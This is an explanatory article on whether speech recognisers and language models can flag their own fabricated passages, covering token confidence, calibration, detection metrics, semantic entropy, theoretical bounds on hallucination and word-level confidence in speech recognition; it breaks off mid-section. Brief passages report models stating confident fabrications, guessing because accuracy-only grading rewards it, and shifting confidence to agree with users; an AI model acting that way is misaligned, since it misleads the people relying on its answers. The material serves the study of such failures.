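# Can transcription and text-generation systems reliably flag their own fabricated passages?

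## What a confidence score is and how a flag is judged

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text, and it sometimes writes words that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an audit of OpenAI's widely used recogniser Whisper, includes a recording in which the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April 2023 Whisper's transcript began "Take the bread and add butter", which is roughly right, and continued: "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The invented sentence has no errors of grammar or spelling that would reveal it. When Whisper transcribed the same recording again in May, it added a different continuation, about egg wash.

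A fabricated span is a stretch of output with no basis in the audio, the source document or the facts. Much of the literature calls it a hallucination. Transcription systems produce fabricated spans, and so do language models, the systems behind chatbots, which invent details such as dates, citations and court cases. Both kinds of system compute a probability for every piece of text they write, and these probabilities might be used to flag doubtful text with little extra computation. Self-flagging means marking the doubtful parts of an output using the system's own probabilities, internal states or self-report, with no outside check. It is reference-free, meaning it doesn't need a correct transcript or answer for comparison, which a system in use never has.

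### Writing one token at a time

Whisper has two main parts. An encoder takes up to 30 seconds of audio and turns it into a series of numerical vectors. A decoder then writes the transcript in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one per step. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the formula:

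$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

Here *h* stands for the encoder's vectors, *y*<sub><*i*</sub> for the tokens already written, and *c* for a short prompt that specifies settings such as the language. In the simplest procedure, the decoder outputs the most probable token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the most probable token is an end marker. A language model works the same way but without *h*, so the next token depends on the user's prompt and the text so far. This matters for measuring doubt because, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a text generator yields a new probability distribution at every token, whereas a system that sorts pictures into fixed classes yields one per picture.

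OpenAI built in the resemblance on purpose. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, calls the decoder "an audio-conditional language model". OpenAI trained it to use earlier text to resolve unclear audio, which helps with mumbled words but also explains how a transcript can continue when there is no speech. The probabilities at each step add up to one whatever the recording contains, so some token always ranks highest. When the audio offers no support, the text so far and the word patterns of the training data determine which token that is. Whisper does have a special token for segments without speech, but it applies to a whole segment, so it doesn't help when a few spoken words precede a long pause. During development, the models also tended to insert speakers' names, nearly always wrong ones, because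 many training transcripts included names. OpenAI corrected this by briefly training the models further on transcripts without them.

Speech recognisers with different designs fail in different ways when the sound drops out. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, blanked out 30% of the audio in a set of about 26,000 short recordings and counted the extra words in the transcripts. The small version of Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops where the decoder kept repeating a phrase. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recogniser built on a pretrained language model, inserted only 1,353 and almost never looped, but 44% of its insertions were words with content of their own. A recogniser with no language model produced phonetic garble. As Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge, the models also differ in training data, so the comparison cannot show that the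 decoder alone caused these differences.

A speech recogniser that stops following the audio does not always produce a plausible sentence. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of two recognisers from other design families, including the last stage of the encoder. A language model judged 354 of the resulting transcripts and classified none as a fluent fabrication. When the damage affected the output, the result was mostly fragments or repeated text, which a reader would notice at once.

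A speech recogniser can invent fluent passages only if its decoder models ordinary text well, as current decoders increasingly do. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking that listed 86 models in March 2026, includes recognisers whose decoders are language models pretrained on large bodies of text and able to work without any audio. *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for language models that accept sound, includes a clip with no intelligible speech. Some models declined to transcribe it, but many others returned specific, well-formed sentences.

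### Three errors that share a name

A mishearing is based on the sound of what was said. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) gives an example in which the speaker says "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch" and the transcript starts "miller made her roughly". The words are wrong, but a reader can often recover the original by saying them aloud.

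When text has no counterpart in the audio, a reader cannot use it to work out what was said. In another of Frieske and Shi's examples, a remark that Captain Lake no longer looked like a London dandy is transcribed as a conversation between Annabel and Aunt Rachel. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to mark such passages in transcripts of company earnings calls, and defined them as output with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. A language model can make the equivalent error by adding something to a summary that is not in the source document. Kang and colleagues class this as a failure of faithfulness to the source.

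A failure of fact is a false statement about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Nothing in the prompt contradicts these answers, so only outside knowledge shows that they are wrong.

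Whether a passage is faithful to its source doesn't depend on whether it is true. A recogniser that correctly writes down a speaker's lie has made no error. In one transcript collected by Koenecke and colleagues, Whisper added a referral to the website of FEMA, the US emergency agency, after a story about a ball and a broken window. The website exists, but nobody in the recording had mentioned it.

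Some errors are hard to classify, and studies differ on which ones count as fabrications. In one recording used by Ginjala and colleagues, the speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Ginjala and colleagues count this as a fabrication, although "grow sea" and "go and see" sound alike. Frieske and Shi reserve the word hallucination for fluent text unrelated to the speech, while Barański and colleagues also count a stray "okay" or "thank you". Fabrication rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even if the recordings are similar.

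The standard measure of transcript quality ignores all of this. Word error rate (WER) adds up the substituted, inserted and deleted words and divides by the number of words spoken:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + I + D}{N}$$

Word error rate (WER) gives a wrong word the same weight whether it is a harmless slip or part of an invented accusation. Frieske and Shi trained a speech recogniser partly on recordings deliberately paired with unrelated sentences. On one standard test, its WER was 6.99%, slightly lower than the 7.27% of the same system trained on clean data. A low WER is therefore not evidence that a system avoids fabrication.

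### From token probabilities to a flag

The decoder first computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, write the confidence of the token *y*<sub>*t*</sub> at step *t* as

$$c(y_t) = \frac{\exp(s_t[y_t])}{\sum_{v} \exp(s_t[v])}$$

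where *s*<sub>*t*</sub>[*v*] is the raw score of token *v* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Readers want flags on words, so the system has to combine its token probabilities into one score per word. Suppose a surname consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. The minimum is 0.30, the product about 0.26 and the mean about 0.72. If the system flags words that score below 0.5, it will flag the surname when it uses the minimum or the product, but not when it uses the mean. But the product shrinks as the number of tokens grows, so a word of five tokens at 0.9 each scores only 0.59.

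Jia and Van hamme score a word by the mean of its pieces' scores, partly because the mean does not penalise long words. In work on *Pisets*, a Whisper-based system for transcribing Russian lectures and interviews, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) found that the minimum and the product worked about equally well and that both beat the mean. That fits the intuition that one wrong piece makes the whole word wrong. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to language models in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They score a name, date or citation by its most suspect token, since in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the final digits may be false.

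Besides token probabilities, a confidence score can come from a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations), from semantic entropy (a measure of how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers), or from a rating the model gives when asked. Whichever score is used, someone has to choose the threshold that turns it into a flag. A strict threshold flags little text but misses many fabrications, and a loose one flags too much.

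Token scores have some inherent weaknesses. A word that the recogniser leaves out has no token and hence no score, so it cannot be flagged. Probability is also split among different spellings of the same word. Bondarenko and colleagues note that Whisper has different token sequences for "cat" and "Cat", and a middling score may reflect only doubt about a capital letter. Many recognisers also use beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts and outputs the one with the best total score. That transcript can contain a token that ranked second at its own step, and the probability of such a token cannot exceed one half, even when it is correct.

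A more basic limitation is that the score is only the probability that a token comes next, given the input and the text so far. It doesn't measure how likely it is that anyone said the word, let alone that the statement is true. Once a decoder has written "In a large mixing", "bowl" is a very likely next word whether or not anyone said it, so a threshold on token probability will probably not flag it.

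### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways that have little to do with each other. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: if the score is calibrated, about 80 are correct. Formally, for every value *p* between 0 and 1,

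$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test can check every value of *p*. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

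Here *n* is the number of predictions, *M* the number of bins, and |*B*<sub>*m*</sub>| the number of predictions in bin *m*.

The weighting matters a great deal for fabrications because easy words dominate the average. In a 1,000-word transcript, one bin might hold 900 words with an average confidence of 0.98, of which 97% are right, and the other 100 words with an average confidence of 0.80, of which only half are right. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.04, which looks excellent, yet the score overstates accuracy by 30 points among the less certain words. Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, would be 0.30. For the plain token probabilities of a recogniser on clean audiobook recordings, Jia and Van hamme report an expected calibration error of 1.75% and a maximum of 20.04%.

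Discrimination is how well a score separates wrong items from right ones by rank, whatever its absolute values. A recogniser that gets 95% of words right and gives every word a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so a corrector cannot use its scores to find the errors. Halving every score in a good system would ruin its calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. For flagging, ranking matters more than calibration, because no threshold can fully separate wrong items from right ones when their scores overlap. Calibration becomes more important when people read the scores themselves.

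The usual measure of discrimination is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated item scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it can make a detector look better than it would be in practice. The best probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on the language model Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUC of 0.90 on long factual answers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the sound names and dates, it caught 72% of the fabricated ones.

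### Counting flags

Once a threshold is fixed, every item is either flagged or not, and the remaining measures are calculated from counts. Recall is the share of fabrications that are flagged, and precision is the share of flags that mark real fabrications. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that are flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are.

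Barański and colleagues tested a detector that reads Whisper's internal activations. It had a precision of 57.8%, a recall of 49.1% and an F1 of 53.1%. It also classified 87.1% of all utterances correctly, but that figure is almost useless for judging the detector. These results imply that only about 15% of the utterances contained a fabrication, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 85% of the time.

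The rarity of fabrications, their base rate, has a still larger effect on precision. On long texts the best probes of Obeso and colleagues have a recall of about 70% at a false positive rate of 10%. Apply a detector with those figures to 1,000 spans, first where 100 are fabricated and then where 10 are:

| | 100 fabrications in 1,000 spans | 10 fabrications in 1,000 spans |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications flagged | 70 | 7 |
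| Fabrications missed | 30 | 3 |
| Sound spans flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Precision | 44% | about 7% |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

The detector is the same in both columns, with the same recall and the same false positive rate. In the first, a reader who follows up a flag finds a fabrication nearly half the time. In the second, about fourteen flags out of fifteen are false alarms. With base rate π, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, the general relation is

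$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

If 1% of spans are fabricated, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7% for half the flags to be right.

A base rate of 1% is realistic for some uses, since Koenecke and colleagues found fabrications in 1.4% of their audio segments. Test sets often contain far more. Barański and colleagues picked recordings on which seven recognisers disagreed, to collect enough fabrications to study, and they warn that the resulting rates do not reflect ordinary use. Precision measured on such a set will not carry over to an ordinary transcript, but recall and the false positive rate might.

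Sayed and colleagues used an automatic flag that fires mainly when a transcript shares no run of four words with the correct text. It fired on fewer than 2% of roughly 10,000 real utterances, so its false positive rate was very low. But a language model acting as judge confirmed only 1 of 185 flagged transcripts as a fluent fabrication for one recogniser, and 8 of 116 for the other. This was partly because fabrications were rare, and partly because most of the flagged transcripts were short sentences in which a single misheard word had broken every run of four. The flag also had the correct transcript to work from, which a system flagging its own fabrications never has.

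Bondarenko and colleagues argue that marking the doubtful places in a transcript lets a corrector go straight to them without reading everything. In their trial on seven Russian lecture recordings, marking about 5% of the words caught 35% of the errors, not counting words the recogniser had dropped. A corrector who read only the marked words would miss the other 65% of the errors and all the dropped words. The usefulness of self-flagging therefore depends on whether the flags find the fabrications, especially those written with high confidence, and whether people who see the flags check the right passages without trusting the unmarked text too much.

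## What theory says token probabilities can reveal about truth

### Calibrated scores, useless flags

Even a perfectly calibrated score can't flag fabricated passages if it is the same for every word. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. The forecasts are calibrated, but they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

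Real scores vary from word to word. Suppose a recogniser writes 10,000 words and scores 9,000 of them at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.60. The system flags every word that scores below 0.7. In the first column of the table, both scores are calibrated. In the second, the words scored at 0.99 are right only 96% of the time.

| | High-scoring words 99% right | High-scoring words 96% right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 9,000 words scored 0.99 | 90 | 360 |
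| Errors among the 1,000 words scored 0.60 | 400 | 400 |
| Errors flagged | 400 of 490 (82%) | 400 of 760 (53%) |
| Precision of the flags | 40% | 40% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.027 |

The same 1,000 words are flagged in both columns, and 400 of them are wrong. A corrector who checks only flagged words cannot notice that the number of missed errors has quadrupled. The increase also barely affects the expected calibration error.

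Recalibrating the scores would not improve recall. Lowering the 9,000 high scores from 0.99 to 0.96 would bring the calibration error back to zero, but all those words would still lie above the threshold, so recall would stay at 53%. Real scores are also harder to correct than those in this example. Jia and Van hamme found that their recogniser's raw scores were too high for some words and too low for others, and they argue that applying the same adjustment to every score handles this mixture poorly.

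Even the calibrated column contains 90 confident errors, which may include the worst in the transcript. If a recogniser invents a fluent sentence and gives its words high scores, nobody checks any of that sentence. In that case, the 82% recall for errors in general is a poor guide to recall for fabrications.

### Doubt about wording and doubt about facts

A language model may give a token a low probability only because the same fact can be worded in several ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that divides its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Neither opening word gets a high probability, although both sentences are true and mean the same thing.

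Competing wordings also lower the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities and so shrinks with length. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes the penalty on length, but as Kuhn and colleagues note, this assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Competing wordings should affect transcription less, because the recording largely fixes the words and leaves only choices such as spelling and punctuation.

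Calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee sensible text. Kalai and Vempala cite trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. These models' token probabilities are naturally calibrated, yet the models mostly produce gibberish.

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to measure uncertainty about meaning. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

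First, the model answers the same question *x* several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. An answer *s* made up of tokens *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on has the probability

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Second, an algorithm sorts the answers into clusters with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model trained to recognise implication makes this judgment, and it considers only whether answers agree, not whether they are true. When Kuhn and colleagues compared its judgments with 300 hand-labelled cases, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The probability of a meaning *c* is the sum over all the answers in its cluster:

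$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Third, semantic entropy is the entropy of these summed probabilities:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of France. If the answers are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the ordinary entropy is 0.94. Merging the first two answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33.

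Some commercial models do not reveal their probabilities. For these, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the share of samples in each cluster as its probability. If ten sampled answers fall into clusters of five, three and two, then

$$SE = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

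where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers that agree form one cluster with probability 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0.

Ten false answers that agree also score 0, because the formula measures only agreement. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with the random seed. One example concerns sotorasib, a drug that acts on a protein variant called KRAS G12C. A model that sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D is confabulating, and its semantic entropy will be high. A model that had learned G12D from faulty text and always repeated it would score 0. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not cover errors of this kind or systematic failures of reasoning.

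Semantic entropy can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging a correct answer. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the language model Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The algorithm flagged the answer because it put the year and the full date in separate clusters.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which here means the spread in one model's own answers. Semantic entropy does not capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information. Disagreement among several separately trained models could reveal some of that uncertainty, but Kuhn and colleagues note that training several large models is often too expensive.

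Semantic entropy predicts wrong answers better than ordinary entropy on question-answering tests, so many of the errors must be of the arbitrary kind. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) also found errors of the other kind, with high token probability and low semantic entropy, even on questions that the same model had answered correctly in another setting.

### Why a good predictor of text states falsehoods

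Arbitrary errors have a statistical explanation. Kalai and Vempala consider facts that no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose 20% of such facts in the training data appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the facts in fresh text from the same source will then be new. A model whose output matches that source must give about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

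In its simplest form, the theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% over training sets:

$$\text{fabrication rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear exactly once, and *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large.

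The proof assumes that the documents are independent draws from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one fact and no falsehoods, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most importantly, it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that relaxes this condition, but the bound becomes very weak when facts follow patterns, as they do for a person who eats the same lunch every day.

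In this theorem, calibration means that the statements a model generates with a given probability occur about that often in the source text, not that confidence matches accuracy. So despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* does not show that a system with well-calibrated confidence scores must fabricate.

The theorem also does not cover every fabrication. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references, since publications usually appear in many places. They also see no statistical reason for a summary or translation to include things that are not in the source, since a system could check its output against the source and discard the mistakes. A speech recogniser could check its output against the recording, so by the same reasoning the theorem gives no grounds for thinking invented speech is unavoidable.

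In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives the rate of false statements from a simpler task, deciding whether a given response is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training data and half are errors picked at random from the set *E* of all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a response if its own probability for that response exceeds 1/|*E*| and rejects it otherwise. Without prompts, and with *V* as the set of valid responses, the result is

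$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate on the "is it valid" test. The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration: the gap between how often the model generates responses above the threshold and how often the training data contain them.

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. The model generates each error above the threshold with probability greater than 1/|*E*|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate. Below the threshold, the model errs on the test by rejecting valid responses. A calibrated model generates low-probability responses about as often as they occur in the training data. Valid ones can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*|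 of what it generates, so the rest of the low-probability responses must be errors.

Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the model rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With one valid answer and δ equal to zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random guess is wrong.

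Such guesses are easy for a system to flag. Each date has a probability of about 0.003, so a threshold on the answer's probability would flag whichever date the model produced. Repeated sampling would also give different dates, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

The inequality shows that a calibrated model that fails the validity test will generate errors, but not that a model that generates errors will fail the test, so it cannot be used to judge how well flags work in general. The test also draws its errors at random, whereas users see the errors the model generates, which tend to be those with higher probabilities. A threshold that separates valid responses from random errors may therefore work much worse on actual output.

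For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues obtain a bound close to the earlier one. With *N* training examples, and with sr as the share of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, a model's error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |*E*<sub>*c*</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to prompt *c*. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a calibrated model trained on a billion examples must err at least 18.9% of the time. With a million examples the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7%, because the third term is still large. The bound is therefore informative only for very large training sets.

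### Objections to the theorems

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework of Kalai and Vempala defines truth only by the source text. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia fabricates whenever it states something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true. They also show that one version of the original bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough, so it doesn't rule out that more data would solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala had avoided this with a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts.

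Das and Srivastava define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. In their framework, a model that innovates will almost certainly fabricate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data alone cannot prevent this. Giving up calibration therefore does not protect against fabrication unless the model also stops producing new statements.

Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, are more optimistic. They respond to a different family of proofs, which use the theory of computation to show that every language model must fail on infinitely many inputs. They accept that result but prove that the probability of meeting such an input can become negligible, given enough good training data. This does not directly contradict Kalai and Vempala, who expect some facts to appear only once however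 large the collection grows. The disagreement is largely about whether it is realistic to have "enough" data for such facts.

Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that fabrication is inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never fabricates. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they also argue that language models can avoid fabrication by abstaining when uncertain.

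### Confident errors from wrong training text

The theorems assume training text without errors, so they leave out the fabrications that are hardest to flag. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

where *p* is the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ is the model's. This loss is lowest when the two are equal. If 90 of 100 training passages on some question give the same wrong answer, the model that fits them best gives that answer a probability of 0.9. As a prediction of what the text says, the score is perfectly calibrated. As a measure of truth, it is badly wrong.

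Wrong labels do the most harm when they all give the same wrong answer. If the 90 wrong passages gave 90 different answers, each would get a probability of 0.01 and the right answer 0.10, and these low scores would show that the answer was uncertain. Kalai and colleagues list the copying of errors from training data as a separate cause of fabrication, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". For a speech recogniser, the labels are the transcripts paired with the training audio. If a recogniser has learned a habit from consistent examples, as Whisper did with speakers' names, nothing in those examples would lead it to give the habit a low score. If the test transcripts share the habit, the scores will even look well calibrated.

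*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues that no automatic detector can learn to recognise fabrications from correct examples alone. Detection becomes possible when the training data also includes false examples labelled by experts. The proof allows a model's internal signals to be informative on average, but it means that the quality of a probe is limited by the labelled errors used to train it.

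### What post-training does to confidence

Few people use a model straight after pretraining. Developers first tune it on example conversations, then apply reinforcement learning, which trains it to produce outputs that earn a reward, such as answers people rate highly or correct solutions to problems. These stages, known as post-training, can reduce fabrication but often damage calibration.

The best-known evidence is OpenAI's 2023 measurement of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. Because each answer was a single letter, probability split among different wordings of the same answer cannot explain the change.

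Later work finds similar effects in other models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual phrasings, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording. In one setting, Simhi and colleagues found that the most confident fifth of wrong answers had probabilities above about 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B and above about 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. A threshold chosen for the base model would miss many more errors in the tuned one.

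Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has the same effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, although the model's reasoning improved. The variance of the confidence scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the scores of right and wrong answers could differ less. Flags depend on how these scores rank answers, and the figures do not show whether that ranking also got worse. Existing methods for repairing calibration during this training worked but reduced accuracy.

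Rewarding correct answers can push a model's confidence too high. Suppose three answers have chances of 40%, 35% and 25% of being right. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them exactly those probabilities. But if a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else 0, a model that samples in those proportions averages 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 0.35 points, while a model that always gives the 40% answer averages 0.40. Training on this reward therefore favours always giving that answer. At that extreme, its probability is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, so neither measure reveals that the answer is a guess, even though it is still wrong 60% of the time.

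Other parts of post-training may contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Models trained on human ratings may shift their confidence to agree with the user.

Losing calibration can be good, at least in the sense of calibration that Kalai and colleagues use. A model that says "I don't know" where its training text would have named a date no longer matches that text, but it fabricates less. They object that the usual tests discourage such answers. Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention scores zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Developers use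 such scores to choose models and training methods, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that this grading helps fabrication persist.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model would do better to abstain and score 0.

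Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested part of this argument on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. In a simple form of self-flagging, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced correct answers from 71% to 61% of questions, and the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. A score that deducts a point for each error therefore rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern. When the questions stated a penalty of 3 points or more for an error, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

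The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores penalise caution. It did not train models under the new scoring, so it leaves untested whether different benchmarks would make models more cautious. The consistency check, in which each model judged whether its two answers were consistent, also missed errors. Among the answers that passed, the share that was wrong ranged from about 13% for Gemini 3 Pro to 37% for Claude Opus 4.5.

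## Tests of word-level confidence in speech recognition

Confidence scores are easier to test in speech recognition than in open-ended text generation, because a careful human transcript shows which words are wrong. Researchers align the recogniser's output with that transcript, label each output word right or wrong, and measure how well the scores separate the right words from the wrong ones. These tests count all recognition errors, most of which are probably ordinary mishearings rather than invented sentences.

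### From lattices to softmax scores

Older recognisers combined separate models of sounds, pronunciations and word sequences. For each recording, they built a lattice, a network of candidate transcripts with a probability for each path. A word's confidence score was its posterior probability, the share of the total probability on paths containing that word. If the paths containing "fifteen" held 0.7 and those containing "fifty" held 0.3, "fifteen" scored 0.7. Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that these scores were too high. The usual explanation is that a lattice holds only a limited number of candidates, so the probability of any left out is shared among those that remain.

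Ragni and colleagues tested repairs on telephone conversations in Georgian, Tagalog and Swahili, where their recognisers had a WER between 34% and 39%. They used a common measure called normalised cross-entropy:

$$\text{NCE} = \frac{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{conf}}}{H_{\text{base}}}$$

Here *H*<sub>conf</sub> is the cross-entropy between the scores and the right-or-wrong labels, and *H*<sub>base</sub> is the cross-entropy when every word gets the recogniser's average accuracy as its score. Perfect scores give an NCE of 1, and a negative NCE means that the scores are worse than that uniform guess. For Georgian, the raw posteriors had an NCE of −0.376. A decision tree that mapped each score to a more realistic one raised the NCE to 0.256, but the AUC stayed at 0.831 because the mapping left the order of the words unchanged. Only a neural network that also used information such as neighbouring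 words and durations improved the ranking, and only slightly, to an AUC of 0.847.

Calibration can reduce overconfidence but also bring the scores of right and wrong words closer together, as *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes for a recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit.

End-to-end recognisers such as Whisper replace the separate models with one neural network. Qiu, He and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence…* that each token in such a system depends on all the tokens before it, so the candidates branch like a tree and no longer give good word posteriors. The simplest substitute is the softmax probability of the chosen token, which also tends to be too high. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation…*, call a recogniser overconfident when the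 median probability of its wrong predictions exceeds 0.9, and describe this as typical of overtrained CTC and transducer models, two common designs.

### Softening the probabilities

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues describe for neural networks in general, divides the raw scores by a number τ, the temperature, before the softmax. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*, write it in terms of the probabilities **p** at one step:

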